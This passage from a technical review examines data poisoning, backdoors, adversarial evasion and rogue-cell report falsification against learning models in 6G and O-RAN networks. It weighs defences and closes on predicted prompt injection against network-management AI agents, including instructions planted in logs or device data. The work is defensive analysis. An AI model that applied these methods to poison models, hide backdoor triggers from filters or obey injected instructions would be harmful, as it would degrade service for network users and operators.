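The attacker had to control three quarters of the vehicles to cause the fall to 53.1%, which is little better than chance. With 25 vehicles poisoned, just over a quarter of the total, cooperation was still clearly better than training alone. It became worse than training alone when half the vehicles had all their labels flipped.

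Jamming can do only limited damage, because if an attacker blocks every exchange of models, each vehicle falls back on its own data and average accuracy returns to 68.1%. Poisoning can push accuracy well below that, so an attacker who can compromise enough vehicles has a reason to prefer it.

In these tests, the attacker chose the vehicles whose own models were most accurate, which an outsider would not normally know. Choosing vehicles by the size of the connected group they usually belonged to, which someone might observe by radio, did more damage. With all labels flipped, accuracy fell to 70.1% with 25 vehicles chosen this way and 61.0% with 47.

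Demir and colleagues conclude that the false labels spread over several hops. The design makes this very likely, but the averages include the poisoned vehicles. Separate figures for honest vehicles, or for vehicles at different distances from a poisoned one, would show how far the damage spread.

### When poisoning seems to help

In some of the vehicle tests, accuracy was higher with more poisoning. When the attacker also jammed 25 vehicles and flipped all the labels, average accuracy was 48.4% with 47 poisoned vehicles and 52.8% with 70.

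Demir and colleagues explain that a larger poisoned group includes more vehicles whose models were poor to begin with. With only two labels, a model that is right 47% of the time would be right 53% of the time if all its answers were reversed. Flipping the labels can therefore seem to improve a bad model.

This explanation does not fit the largest rise, from 60.0% to 70.8%, which occurred when only half the labels were flipped. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so they can't correct a bad model. The published averages have no error margins, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of the rise.

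Average accuracy is also an unreliable sign of poisoning because an attack can succeed while accuracy stays high. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) compares flipping 1% of the labels in network traffic data with altering the input features of 1% of the examples. Flipping labels reduced accuracy to about 4%, a surprisingly large drop that any operator would notice. Altering features left accuracy at about 96%, although the attack succeeded about 96% of the time.

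### Poisoned data from generative models

A flipped label contradicts its example, and the resulting update often stands out. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this with a *diffusion model*, which produces realistic data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They deliberately made theirs crude, using about 20 large steps instead of 1,000 small ones, and added a random disturbance to guide it. The model produced vague, noisy pictures that kept their correct labels and looked broadly like real data. Dishonest participants trained on these pictures in the normal way.

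The simulation had 100 participants, of whom the server picked 20 per round. In the hardest task, the model had to recognise 100 kinds of object and the participants' data differed. The model's accuracy on this task was 53.4% without an attack.

| Dishonest participants | Flipped labels | Data from a GAN | Data from the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.1% | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 49.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
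| 20% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| 30% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

The diffusion model did two to six percentage points more damage than flipped labels, but the older GAN method did slightly more when many participants were dishonest. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the diffusion attack did only 1.5 points of damage even when 30% of participants were dishonest.

The diffusion model's main advantage over a GAN was that it made the malicious updates harder to detect. Data from a GAN tend to be too alike, so the malicious updates form an unusually tight cluster that a detector can look for. The diffusion model's output varied about as much as real data, and the eight detection methods that Sun and colleagues tried mostly failed against it.

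Robust aggregation gave mixed results. Sun and colleagues tested it with a larger model and 30% dishonest participants:

| How the server combined updates | 100 kinds of object, before and after the attack | Ten kinds of object, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.0% → 55.3% | 90.3% → 84.7% |
| MultiKrum | 52.7% → 50.7% | 83.5% → 82.8% |
| LASA, which filters updates layer by layer | 64.0% → 61.2% | 92.0% → 85.8% |

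The attack barely affected MultiKrum, but on the harder task MultiKrum lowered performance by 13 points even without an attack, more than the attack did under plain averaging. LASA worked well on the harder task but hardly helped on the easier one. Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack is a substantial threat to every defence they tested, which seems too strong for LASA on the harder task.

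The attack takes fairly little computation. Producing 3,000 pictures took about three and a half minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 24 minutes for an ordinary diffusion model. A small device might not manage this, but an attacker could train the model on a server and send it to the devices. All the tests used pictures, including vehicle photographs that the paper calls "wireless-specific", and none of the models controlled a network.

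### Imitating radio measurements

In *A Trust-By-Learning Framework for Secure 6G Wireless Networks*, Munir, Proddatoori and colleagues (2025) used the kind of data an operator's models would receive. They took signal strength, channel quality and similar measurements from a public 5G data set, recorded while people used Amazon and Netflix and downloaded files. They then trained a GAN, an autoencoder and a variant of the autoencoder to imitate these measurements.

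The imitations were recognisably different from the originals. In the real Amazon data, the correlation between signal strength and the strength of the neighbouring cell was 0.76. It was 0.94 in the autoencoder's data and 0.24 in the GAN's. An operator with enough genuine records could check for such differences.

A bigger problem is that the autoencoder was trained only to reproduce the real measurements as closely as possible. A perfect copy of a true measurement is true, so it would do no harm. To poison a model, an attacker would also have to alter the copies so that they lead to bad decisions. Munir and colleagues show that generative models can produce plausible measurements, which would be useful in an attack, but they did not train the autoencoder to make those measurements harmful.

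Their defence gives each service a software agent that decides whether to trust the reported measurements. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of reasoning from incomplete evidence that assesses both how strongly the evidence supports a claim and how far it leaves the claim possible. The agent learns to maximise a trust score, which combines these two quantities and multiplies the result by the channel quality. But the attacker can invent the channel quality measurement too, so if the agent takes it from the report, a device could raise its own trust score by reporting an excellent connection.

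The agents' scores settled at stable values during training, about 1,047 per episode for Netflix and 1,460 for downloads. Stable scores do not prove that the agents rejected false data or protected users. The paper's abstract also gives trust scores of 0.972, 0.922 and 0.892, but these measure how strongly two of the generated quantities depend on each other, not the share of attacks stopped. A convincing test would compare the service users receive under attack with and without the agents.

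So far, generative AI has mainly helped attackers avoid detection and work with less information. The GAN-based sleep-control attack needed only the shared model, and it got past a filter that partly stopped the reversed-goal attack. But the reversed-goal attack cut throughput by nearly twice as much, with no generative AI and almost no extra computing.

### Models trained by separate owners

The 20 base stations in the main simulation could all belong to one operator, but the most important case for untrusted subnetworks is a model trained by nodes with different owners.

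*Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) explains why models trained by several domains are likely in 6G. Operators, equipment vendors, cloud providers and industrial customers would all have useful data, but privacy rules and commercial interests would stop them from handing it to one collector. Perin and colleagues expect "partially trusted participation" in joint training. They also want the resulting models to trigger actions automatically, such as changing the network's configuration or blocking access. This is a position paper without an experiment, but poisoning could quickly affect service in the network it describes.

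Obvious places to test this would be the NWDAF, which is the core's analytics function, and *network slices*, which are virtual networks that share equipment but serve different customers. No published experiment seems to have poisoned a federated NWDAF or a model trained by slices with different owners.

Work on federated NWDAFs has mostly examined risks other than poisoning by a contributor. In *Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks* (2020), core functions train a model on their own data and the NWDAF combines their updates. Its trust model considers whether the NWDAF might learn the functions' private data or interfere with their messages. *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* (2023) describes a working system with one central NWDAF that trains models and several local ones that use them. It mentions that an attacker could alter a model on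 its way to a local NWDAF, and leaves protection to future work. A digital signature would largely prevent such tampering, but not poisoning by a contributor.

The closest substitute for a test of a poisoned NWDAF is a simulated attack on traffic forecasts, which an NWDAF also produces. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) uses real traffic data from Milan and adds fake base stations to a group that trains a forecasting model. The attack succeeded without breaking into any genuine station. A defence that discards a varying number of extreme values for each parameter worked better than the alternatives tested. Strict authentication should keep out fake stations, but it would not exclude the car-parts factory, which would be a genuine member of the group.

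The best parallel for domains with separate owners comes from ordinary computer security. In *ENTENTE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) divided real network logs among simulated organisations, which jointly trained a model to detect intruders from records of which machines communicate. To hide a later intrusion, the attacker added the same suspicious connections to the training data in advance so that they would look normal. It also enlarged its model update to give it more influence.

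Xu and colleagues limited the size of each update, which kept the attack's success rate below 10% in one set-up. Without the limit, attacks succeeded more often, and a very large update could prevent training from finishing. This attacker has a clearer motive than most because it gains something specific while the model continues to work for everyone else.

Some defences use evidence other than the model updates. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues, 2025) analyses the traffic of each participating device to predict whether it is reliable, and changes the set of participants accordingly. Traffic can provide the extra evidence an operator needs to tell an attacker from an honest but unusual participant. The method suits devices that a botnet has taken over, since their traffic changes, but it would not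 reveal a factory owner who submits false updates from machines that otherwise behave normally.

### From the simulations to an operator's network

| Simulated task | Participants | Dishonest share | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting base stations to sleep | 20 | 15–25% | Throughput and energy efficiency |
| Recognising floods of vehicle messages | 94 with data | 27–74% | Accuracy |
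| Recognising objects in pictures | 100, with 20 per round | 5–30% | Accuracy |

The studies assume large shares of dishonest participants. Some set an upper limit in advance. *WeiDetect* (2025), a defence for jointly trained intrusion detectors, assumes that attackers control at most a third of the participants. Whether an attacker could reach even 15% depends mostly on the size of the scheme, since 15% is three sites out of 20 but 150 out of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues expect few attackers in practice because each participant takes effort to compromise. But in a scheme of 20, a single owner or supplier could already control three sites. Small schemes among industrial customers are therefore much more exposed than schemes with thousands of independent members.

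Differences between domains matter at least as much. When Zhang and colleagues gave every station identical traffic, three poisoned updates were clearly separate from the honest ones. With realistic differences in traffic, the two groups were hard to tell apart. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (Ferrag and Kantarci, 2023) measured the effect on a model that classifies cyberattacks. Poisoning reduced the model's accuracy from 94.9% to 86.0% when the participants' data were alike, and from 94.2% to 30.0% when they differed. Without poisoning, the differences reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an operator could run a scheme with very different members for years without seeing how vulnerable it was.

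Model accuracy is a poor guide to service quality, because the harm depends on what the network does with a wrong answer. The sleep-control study measures service directly, but its simulated network lacks some ordinary protections. It deploys each new model without testing it, and it has no fixed rule for waking the small stations when the large one is overloaded. An operator that noticed the problem could keep every small station awake, which would restore the capacity and lose only the energy savings.

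A network operator would probably notice the reversed-goal attack. A 69% loss of throughput would be obvious in routine statistics, and the simulated performance declined gradually over training, which would give staff some time to react. A 10% loss from data poisoning could be mistaken for the effect of a busy month. A backdoor might cause no loss until its trigger appeared, and Demir and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. The simulations therefore best measure the attacks that are easiest to notice, while an attacker who wants to keep a dishonest subnetwork in the scheme has good reason to choose one that is harder to detect.

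## Testbed attacks on open radio network controllers

In a testbed, at least part of the network is real equipment, or software that an operator could install. Testbeds can therefore show what a simulation may leave out, such as whether false data reach a model in time to change its decision. Much of the testbed research covers attacks on O-RAN controllers, probably because the controller software is free and anyone can write an xApp for it.

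### From measurement to command

O-RAN divides a base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit for the most urgent processing and a central unit for the rest. The distributed and central units exchange messages with the near-real-time controller over an interface called E2. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The base station sends reports about its cells and the devices they serve, such as throughput, signal strength and the share of capacity in use.
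2. A monitoring xApp writes the reports to a database that all the xApps share.
3. Other xApps read the records, and their models make a prediction or choose an action.
4. The controller sends a command back over E2, and the base station carries it out.

The whole cycle takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The slower, non-real-time controller runs its own applications, called *rApps*, and sends policies to the faster one. A policy might set how much better a neighbouring cell must be before a device switches to it.

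Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, timed this cycle on a working testbed. With four numerical measurements as input, the cycle took 56 milliseconds, including 52 to receive the measurements and 2 to run the model. With a *spectrogram*, a picture of a signal's power at each frequency over time, it took 546 milliseconds, including 44 to run the model. An attacker who wants to alter a record before the model reads it has well under a second, but one who controls the source of the measurements can falsify them before the cycle starts.

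### A rogue cell that attracts other operators' users

*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studies a network in which different operators run cells under one controller. Operators already share a good deal of equipment. In the UK, for example, four use the same indoor cells. When a device connects through another operator's cell, its home operator pays the cell's owner, who can therefore earn more by attracting more devices.

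This is the closest any testbed comes to a partly untrusted domain. The company that runs the car-parts factory's private network would be in the same position as the rogue cell's owner if it connected its cells to the operator's controller.

The attack targets traffic steering, which involves several xApps. One looks for devices whose service seems unusually poor. For each such device, the traffic-steering xApp requests forecasts from a third xApp, the *quality predictor*, which estimates the service the device would get from each neighbouring cell. The traffic-steering xApp then applies the current policy and either keeps the device on its current cell or orders a handover.

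The quality predictor uses *vector autoregression*, a linear method that forecasts several related measurements from their recent values. A simplified version with one measurement would be

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = c + a\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the latest throughput. If $a$ is 0.6, overstating the throughput by 10 megabits per second raises the forecast by 6. The real model has more inputs, but false reports enter its forecasts in much the same way.

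The rogue cell's owner first trains an imitation of the quality predictor, which requires knowing what kind of traffic steering the network uses. The owner then sorts the imitation's forecasts into four levels, from poor to excellent, and searches for small changes to the cell's reports that raise the forecast by at least one level. Finally, the cell sends the altered reports through its normal connection. When a nearby device's service worsens, the predictor overrates the rogue cell, so the controller moves the device there.

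Aizikovich and colleagues connected a simulated radio network to real, open-source controller software from the O-RAN Software Community. The simulator had six cells and 50 moving devices. It sent reports to the controller and carried out the handovers the controller ordered. The real software therefore stored the false reports and acted on them, but the radio signals and the users were simulated.

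The table gives the average number of devices on each cell. The two attacks started from different arrangements of devices, so each has its own honest run for comparison.

| Cell | Cell 5 rogue: honest run → attack | Cells 1 and 5 rogue: honest run → attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 → 8.8 | 9.0 → 13.8 |
| 2 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 4.3 → 3.7 |
| 3 | 14.0 → 14.3 | 6.8 → 5.6 |
| 4 | 4.6 → 3.8 | 11.0 → 8.5 |
| 5 | 4.3 → 10.6 | 4.6 → 11.2 |
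| 6 | 14.3 → 8.2 | 14.3 → 7.2 |

A single rogue cell ended up with about 2.5 times as many devices as in the honest run. Aizikovich and colleagues describe this as 248.5% more, but that figure is the new number as a percentage of the old one, so the increase is 148.5%. The rogue cell gained about six devices and its neighbour, cell 6, lost about six, so nearly all of the loss fell on one cell. Two rogue cells together served half of all the devices, compared with 27% in the honest run.

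The attack clearly changed which cells served which devices. How much it harmed users is less certain, because the study reports no measurements of their service after the handovers. Cell 6 was the busiest cell in the honest runs, so some of the devices that left it may have been no worse off. It is easier to infer that the owner of cell 6 lost income. The results also seem to come from one honest run and one attacked run in each case, although chance is unlikely to explain such a large shift. The rogue cell served at most seven devices at any time in the honest run and at least seven throughout the attack.

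The testbed results lack a useful comparison with a cruder false report, such as one that overstates the cell's throughput by a fixed amount. If that worked equally well, the imitation model would be unnecessary, and a controller that followed fixed rules would be just as easy to fool. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule, in which an xApp gives a device one more block of radio capacity for each set amount by which its reported throughput falls short. A cell that understates the throughput by three times that amount gets three extra blocks, although neither the cell nor the xApp uses machine learning.

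### Detecting a cell's false reports

Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector, MARRS, which trains two autoencoders for each cell. The first compresses the cell's recent reports. The second reconstructs those reports from their compressed form and an average of the other cells' compressed reports. MARRS raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, because a large error means that the reports don't fit the cell's usual behaviour or the state of the rest of the network.

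The table compares it with three simpler detectors. The F1 score combines *precision* $p$, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall* $r$, the share of malicious reports that the detector catches, as $F_1 = 2pr/(p+r)$.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest | 83.7% | 0.69 |
| One-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal records | 87.1% | 0.73 |
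| Simple autoencoder | 87.3% | 0.884 |
| MARRS | 99.2% | 0.978 |

The comparison with other cells helped. The first autoencoder on its own reached 91.7% accuracy.

MARRS caught every malicious report in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 18% of the test data was malicious and that about 1% of the legitimate data triggered an alarm. Attacks would presumably be much rarer in a real network. If one record in 1,000 were malicious, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Aizikovich and colleagues also tested a version that raises an alarm only if most or all records in a sequence look suspicious. This removed the false alarms in their test, though a stricter rule can also miss attacks.

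MARRS was tested only against an attacker who did not know about it. The rogue cell's false reports were chosen to fool the quality predictor, with no attempt to keep the detector's error low. A better-informed owner could train a copy of MARRS and send only reports that fool the predictor without raising the copy's error. That would be harder than fooling the predictor alone, because the owner would have to estimate what the other cells were reporting. MARRS also learns normal behaviour from data assumed to be honest, so if a cell had sent false reports since it joined, they would be part of the normal pattern.

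Alimohammadi and colleagues tested a different detector, which checks reports before the xApps use them and labels the suspicious ones, leaving each xApp to decide how to handle them. The detector works whether an intruder altered the reports on the E2 link or a compromised base station sent them. Its detection rate ranged from 62% to 99% and was higher for larger changes and longer series of reports. All the changes were random, but a deliberate attacker would probably choose small ones, which were the hardest to detect.

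They also rated how much harm false reports could do to each use of the controller. Traffic steering and energy saving got the highest rating, because a wrong decision could cut off many users or switch off the cells that serve them. These ratings are judgements, but a test of an energy-saving rApp supports the rating for energy saving.

### A malicious xApp beside its victim

Chiejina and colleagues attacked from inside the controller. Their testbed transmitted real radio signals between one user device and a base station, both built from open-source software and programmable radios. A third radio acted as a jammer, and the controller ran on a separate server.

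The victim was an xApp that detected jamming. When it found no jammer, the controller set the base station to use the fastest available transmission scheme. Otherwise, the base station adapted its speed to the conditions. The attacker was another xApp that could change records in the shared database. The attack assumed full knowledge of the victim's model and used two gradient methods, the single-step FGSM and the iterative PGD, to make jammed signals look clean.

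| Victim's input | Accuracy without attack | Under attack | Under attack, after defensive distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Signal quality, data rate, block errors and transmission scheme | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

These figures are for the largest changes that Chiejina and colleagues allowed. A person could see much smaller changes to a spectrogram, but nobody inspects the spectrograms while the loop is running because it takes only half a second.

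The jammer was active for the second half of a three-minute test. The attack hid the jammer from the victim, so the base station kept using the fast scheme. Throughput fell and more blocks of data arrived with errors. FGSM did slightly more harm than PGD, although PGD is usually the stronger method. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to PGD taking longer to alter the latest record. A simulation that ignored computing time would probably have shown PGD doing more harm.

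The attacker needed both an xApp on the controller and a strong jammer nearby. The damage also depended on the unusual choice to let the model turn off speed adaptation. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that 5G links normally survive jamming by adapting their speed and resending lost data. If the base station had returned to adaptive speed whenever too many blocks failed, the false prediction would probably have done much less harm.

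### Whether the defences survive a better attack

The recovery to 96% and 98.3% came from *defensive distillation*, which trains one network on another's softened answers. A classifier gives each possible answer $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature. With scores of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at $T = 1$, but 55% and 45% at $T = 20$. Chiejina and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature, then trained a second network with the same structure to match both the correct answers and the first network's probabilities. They used the second network in the xApp.

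Distillation is meant to leave an attacker with little gradient to follow. But a weak gradient can stop an attack program without making the model robust, as it did in the simulations of neural receivers. Carlini and Wagner had already broken distillation on image classifiers in 2017 with a stronger attack. Chiejina and colleagues leave that attack, among others, for future work. They report good results only against two standard gradient attacks, the kind that distillation is best suited to stop.

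A later study, *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025), tested the defence harder. It attacked the same jamming detector on a similar testbed, but the attacker did not know the model. The attacker observed the detector's inputs and outputs, trained an imitation of the model, and used it to design changes to the inputs.

Speed was again a problem. Designing a separate change for each spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with one imitation, so the attacker would have missed 64.5% of the spectrograms. With another imitation it took 4 seconds, and the attacker would have missed 87.5%. Gajjar and colleagues solved this by preparing in advance a single change that works on many inputs and takes almost no time to add to a record.

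They conclude that the black-box attack is on a par with white-box ones, but this seems to overstate how well the prepared change works. At the size limit where Chiejina and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero, the change designed on the best imitation left the victim right 98.8% of the time. The attacker had to raise the limit fivefold to bring accuracy down to 37%, and changes that large would be easier for an operator to detect.

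Distillation gave little protection against this attack. The undefended model failed when the average size of the attacker's changes reached around 0.16, and distillation raised that threshold by only 0.05. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, raised it by 0.16, roughly doubling the change needed.

Chiejina and colleagues had instead found that distillation was clearly better than adversarial training. The most likely reason is that they trained on input changes of only one size, then tested changes up to five times as large. Gajjar and colleagues trained on seven sizes that covered the whole range. An operator choosing between the two defences should give more weight to Gajjar and colleagues' result, because it compares distillation with adversarial training that was done properly.

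Neither study tested an attacker who set out to defeat a particular defence. Gajjar and colleagues came closer, because an imitation of a defended model also copies some effects of the defence. But they generated the adversarial training examples with the same imitation that the attacker used, which favours the defence as much as possible. An attacker with a different imitation might do better.

Their second target was the energy-saving rApp, which reads how busy each cell is and decides whether to switch extra capacity cells on or off. They trained and tested its model on 40 days of records from a real city network. With the most effective imitation, a prepared change caused a wrong decision in 90% of attempts, and the exact decision the attacker wanted in 69%. The attacker has more time here because an rApp may act only every few minutes or hours.

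Gajjar and colleagues then measured the effect in a network emulator. The attack switched off two of the six capacity cells at a busy time. Users of those two cells moved to the cell that provides basic coverage, which could not carry the extra traffic, and throughput dropped sharply. A simple rule against switching off heavily loaded cells could prevent this, provided that the load data comes directly from the base stations and not from the database that the attacker can alter.

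### Attacks that need no false prediction

A malicious xApp often has more direct ways to cause damage than fooling another xApp's model. In *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024) analysed what a malicious xApp could do to traffic steering, but ran no experiment. They assumed that the xApp could read and write the shared database and send commands to base stations.

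Such an xApp could poison training data, change a model's inputs or gather enough information to copy it. It could also carry out attacks that do not involve machine learning, such as redirecting messages between xApps with false routing tables, flooding the message system, or creating so many conflicting requests that legitimate ones get stuck. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) describes another such attack, in which an attacker uses the controller to send users' traffic along routes that lead nowhere.

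An xApp that can command base stations could order the bad handover itself. Falsifying another xApp's data makes more sense if the attacker can write data but not send commands, or wants the legitimate xApp to take the blame. The high-accuracy laboratory attacks therefore matter most on controllers that carefully restrict which xApps can send commands but not which can write data.

Some attacks on models are also very easy to block. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), a malicious xApp replaces letters in network messages with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, so an anomaly detector may fail to recognise the messages. An operator could block this by rejecting any message that contains characters the protocol does not use.

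A backdoor is harder to prevent because the malicious xApp can also perform a legitimate function. Operators may buy trained xApps from outside suppliers without being able to inspect the models. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an xApp with a backdoor that degrades service when a trigger appears in the network measurements. It cites earlier work by Lacava and colleagues that showed such a backdoor is practical on a real O-RAN testbed.

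Their defence filters the measurements before the xApp receives them. Measurements such as throughput and signal quality usually rise and fall together, so normal records occupy only a small part of the space of possible records. The operator runs the xApp in a clean environment, finds the main directions in which its inputs vary, and filters out variation in all other directions. Suppose two measurements normally change by equal amounts in the same direction. The filter completely removes a trigger that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, but it leaves a trigger that lowers both by 1 unchanged.

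Uddin and colleagues tested the filter on recorded O-RAN measurements with four kinds of backdoor. It restored the xApp's full performance in every case. But in the main test they confined the triggers to the part of the input that the filter removes, so this result follows almost directly from the algebra. When they let the trigger resemble normal variation, performance recovered less, and the detector that comes with the filter did no better than chance. A supplier who knew about the filter would choose that kind of trigger. A nonlinear classifier could still perfectly separate records with and without the trigger, which suggests the weakness is in the linear filter, not the data.

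The supplier also needs a way to put the trigger into the live measurements, which a dishonest cell could do through its ordinary reports. The car-parts factory and an xApp supplier could therefore carry out the attack together, even though the factory has no access to the controller.

### What each attacker needs

| Attacker | Access it needs | What it can falsify | What access control would stop |
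|---|---|---|---|
| User device | A subscription and control of the device's software | Its own measurements | Devices without a subscription, but not a subscriber's false reports |
| Cell | A connection to the controller as a recognised base station | Reports about itself and the devices it serves | Impostors, but not a recognised cell that sends false reports |
| xApp | Installation on the controller, and permission to change data that others use | Records about any cell in the database | Changes to other xApps' data, but not harmful use of its own permissions |

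A user device is the easiest entry point for an attacker to obtain, but it has the narrowest reach. Aizikovich and colleagues describe earlier work in which devices sent manipulated signals that misled the controller's anomaly detection and service-quality models. They also cite a study by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which altered user measurements reduced the coverage of a learned traffic-steering system by up to 50%, compared with up to 25% for jamming. One ordinary subscriber's device would probably have much less effect because it can alter only its own measurements.

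An attacker with a cheap radio may be able to slow a network by jamming it, without having to fool a model. On Bogucka and colleagues' hardware testbed, 95% of test packets normally made the round trip within 40 milliseconds. Continuous jamming raised this time to 80 milliseconds, and jamming that switched on and off every tenth of a second raised it to about 200. An xApp that detected the jamming and switched to the slowest, most reliable transmission scheme brought both figures down to between 50 and 60 milliseconds.

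That xApp detects jamming from the devices' own messages about which blocks they received correctly. A device could falsely report losses, and the xApp would then move it to the slow scheme. Bogucka and colleagues note that the slow scheme uses more radio capacity and can reduce the number of devices a cell serves. They did not test false reports, but a device could affect its neighbours this way by falsifying only its own data.

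A cell is harder for an attacker to get because the controller has to accept it. In *Security evaluation of 6G-oriented and O-RAN networks through targeted attacks* (2026), a rogue distributed unit replaced a genuine one in a virtual testbed. It interrupted service and exposed unencrypted data from an electric car charging application. The attack relied on an unprotected link inside the base station, and the study's conclusions apply only to networks without the relevant protections. Authentication and encryption on that link should keep out this rogue unit, but not Aizikovich and colleagues' rogue cell.

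The malicious xApp can do the most, but only because the operator installs it and gives it permissions. Gajjar and colleagues list the safeguards O-RAN specifies, including signed certificates, checks that nobody has altered the software, and role-based permissions. If the attacking xApp had read-only access to the jamming detector's records, the attack by Chiejina and colleagues would fail at its first step. *Quantum-Based Solutions for Security Enhancement in Open Radio Access Networks* (Ngo, Raveendranathan and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting each xApp to the functions, cells, data and time period it has declared.

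*Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* cites the O-RAN Alliance's own security group as saying that databases, including the shared one, lack strong access control. Gajjar and colleagues write that most controllers do not monitor what an xApp does after installation, so harmful code can pass the checks by staying inactive until they are over.

Read-only access can also be dangerous. In an experiment by Gajjar and colleagues, an authorised outside customer received the controller's analysis of network traffic and passed it to a jammer. The jammer transmitted only at the right moments and did nearly as much damage as one that was always on, while using much less energy and time. A factory that buys such data to plan its production could misuse it in the same way.

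The largest losses of accuracy therefore come from the attacker that an operator can most easily exclude. A rogue cell causes smaller losses in the laboratory, but access rules do not weaken its attack even when they all work. The operator could detect a rogue cell by comparing each forecast with the service that devices actually get after the handover. Measuring traffic in the core network would be more reliable than using the devices' own reports, because the rogue cell relays those reports and could alter them.

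## Tests of malicious instructions to AI-managed networks

A subnetwork that is allowed to send intents to the operator can get a bad decision by asking for one, without falsifying any measurements. Researchers have tested whether software can spot harmful requests, and whether text written by an attacker can make an AI agent choose a harmful action. They have mostly used constructed data and simulated tools, so the effect on users of a real network is still largely unknown.

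### From a request to a network policy

Suppose the car-parts factory asks for a steady video link to its remote crane during the day shift. In a 2024 conference paper, de Trizio, Sciddurlo and colleagues, in *A Novel Malicious Intent Detection Approach in Intent-Based Enterprise Networks*, describe four steps that turn such a request into settings:

1. The system extracts the details, such as the crane, the video service and the hours.
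2. It rewrites them in a formal language for intents.
3. It shows the result to the user, who confirms or corrects it.
4. It compiles the intent into commands or policies and applies them to the equipment.

The confirmation step catches misunderstandings but not attacks, because an attacker will happily confirm a harmful request.

According to *IntentWeave* (Mekrache, Ghebache and colleagues, 2026), most existing systems need structured inputs, but the industry is moving towards ordinary language interpreted by AI agents. The risk depends on what the model is allowed to produce. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 139 groups of papers, distinguishes three ways of reaching a decision. The model can select from options that the controller supplies, or it can generate something new, such as a configuration. In the third, a fixed program computes the answer once the request is in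 formal terms. Most of the systems combine at least two.

Daniel, Alhussein and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled NWDAF*, built a system of the first kind. It matches an operator's plain-language request to one of seven predefined categories and makes the corresponding call to the NWDAF, the core's analytics function. It chose the right category 98.43% of the time. The short list limits what an attacker can achieve, but one of the permitted requests cancels the NWDAF's reports from the function that registers devices, which would leave the analytics without some of their data.

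A model that generates configurations has no such list. Li and colleagues point out that its output can be correctly formatted and still exceed a quota that several customers share.

The review also suggests that language models are not ready for the fastest control loops. Fifty of the 139 groups claim that their system fits a control loop or time limit, but only four support this with a matching measurement, and all four include a fixed computation. Agents are more likely to be used first for slower management tasks.

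### Where agents would sit in the 6G core

Each of the three designs that 3GPP is considering for AI in the core network would give the operator a different chance to stop a harmful instruction.

| Design | Where the operator could check the AI's actions |
|---|---|
| Dedicated agent functions | At the agent's output, or at each core function it calls as a tool |
| AI inside existing functions | Separately in each function |
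| Separate AI domain | At the translator between the AI and the conventional core |

The separate domain looks safest, but only if the translator accepts a narrow set of requests. A translator that converted every instruction would also convert the harmful ones. Kheirkhah notes that this design needs new interfaces between the two domains, which may complicate it. The dedicated agents would avoid that boundary, but they would use registration and discovery methods designed for functions with predictable behaviour.

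3GPP also has to decide how an intent travels from a device or application to the core. Kheirkhah says the agent design could use the signalling that controls the connection, the ordinary data connection, or a new channel for AI services. If intents travel as ordinary data, the functions that carry them may not interpret their contents, so the first real check might be at the agent.

The control gate proposed for every AI-driven action would work at the level of a whole domain, the network or a single function. Operators could use it to override the AI or fall back to conventional operation. The gate would limit what an agent can do, but operators would still need a way to recognise harmful requests within those limits.

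Several papers predict that agents will be vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads. In *6G Needs Agents*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) propose a layer of agents above conventional network functions. Their security section lists prompt injection, poisoned telemetry and impersonation of agents as risks. Their experiments compared the models' accuracy, speed and memory use but did not include any attacks, so these risks are predictions.

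*Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) argues that many agents would depend on one shared model, which would take instructions from enterprise customers as well as operators. A weakness in that model could therefore affect the whole network. According to *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026), an attacker could place malicious instructions in system logs or device information at the edge of the network. The attack might then spread to other parts of the network through a common protocol that agents use to share context. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't establish how often such an attack would succeed.

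### Harmful intents hidden among ordinary ones

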